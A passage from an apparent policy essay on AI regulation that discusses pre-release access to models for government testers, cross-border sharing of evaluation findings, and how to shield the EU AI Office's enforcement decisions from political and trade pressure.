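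Legal powers to access models before release are less clear. Britain's institute tests unreleased models by agreement. In the EU, Virkkunen's broad reading of the Act would let the Commission insist on access, but lawyers dispute that reading. Developers object that mandatory access would delay releases and that results from an unfinished model can mislead. The concern about delay is fair, though a legal deadline for the testers would limit it. Without a clear power, the company also chooses who gets access. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity, but it cannot classify a model or fine anyone.

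Sharing confidential findings across borders depends on agreements that mostly do not exist. The testing institutes' international network is developing common approaches to evaluation and documentation, according to Christoph, but its members have no right to each other's files. Finland and Norway want an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries and the EU support them, according to Uuk. Virkkunen has also called for national safety organisations to cooperate more closely. The American government opposes international regulation because it thinks this would hold back innovation. Companies worry that a secret given to one government may end up helping a rival in another country. An agreement to share only training compute figures and incident reports would expose much less than one covering weights or source code, and would still let two regulators catch a company that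 gave them different figures.

### Independence from political direction

The Commission's political leaders both decide whether to fine a model's provider and negotiate with the provider's government. Soares reports that in July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Officials working on a case will know about these political risks without being told.

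A regulator may also be pressed to enforce more, and it should be able to resist calls for a quick fine, just as it should resist calls not to fine at all. After the summer's hacking incidents, Voss said that enforcement was not at the level he would like, according to Uuk. Voss belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Civil-society groups had already asked von der Leyen to use the new powers before they took effect.

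Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final Act put the Office inside the Commission. Apart from the legal limits on what an EU agency may decide, the main objection to Parliament's design is that a small agency with no other business could find it harder to resist pressure from a large company or a foreign president than the Commission, which can use EU trade policy to defend a decision. That objection holds only if the Commission wants to defend the decision. According to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to strengthen regulation, because of what it might cost if other countries did not follow.

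The same problem exists outside Brussels. Britain's institute, CAISI and South Korea's science ministry are also part of their governments. California's Attorney General is elected, which gives some distance from the governor but not from voters or donors. The European Central Bank has the kind of protection that Parliament intended for the AI Office. The EU treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments, and the banks it supervises pay for that work through fees.

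Some of that protection would not require a new agency. The AI Office could have a budget that does not compete with AI subsidies, and a director whom the Commission could dismiss only for serious misconduct. The Commission could also commit to deciding within a fixed time whether to open a case, and to publishing its reasons when it declines. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether it dropped a case because the evidence was poor or because the timing was bad for a trade deal. Published reasons would allow Parliament, the press and the scientific panel to challenge the decision.
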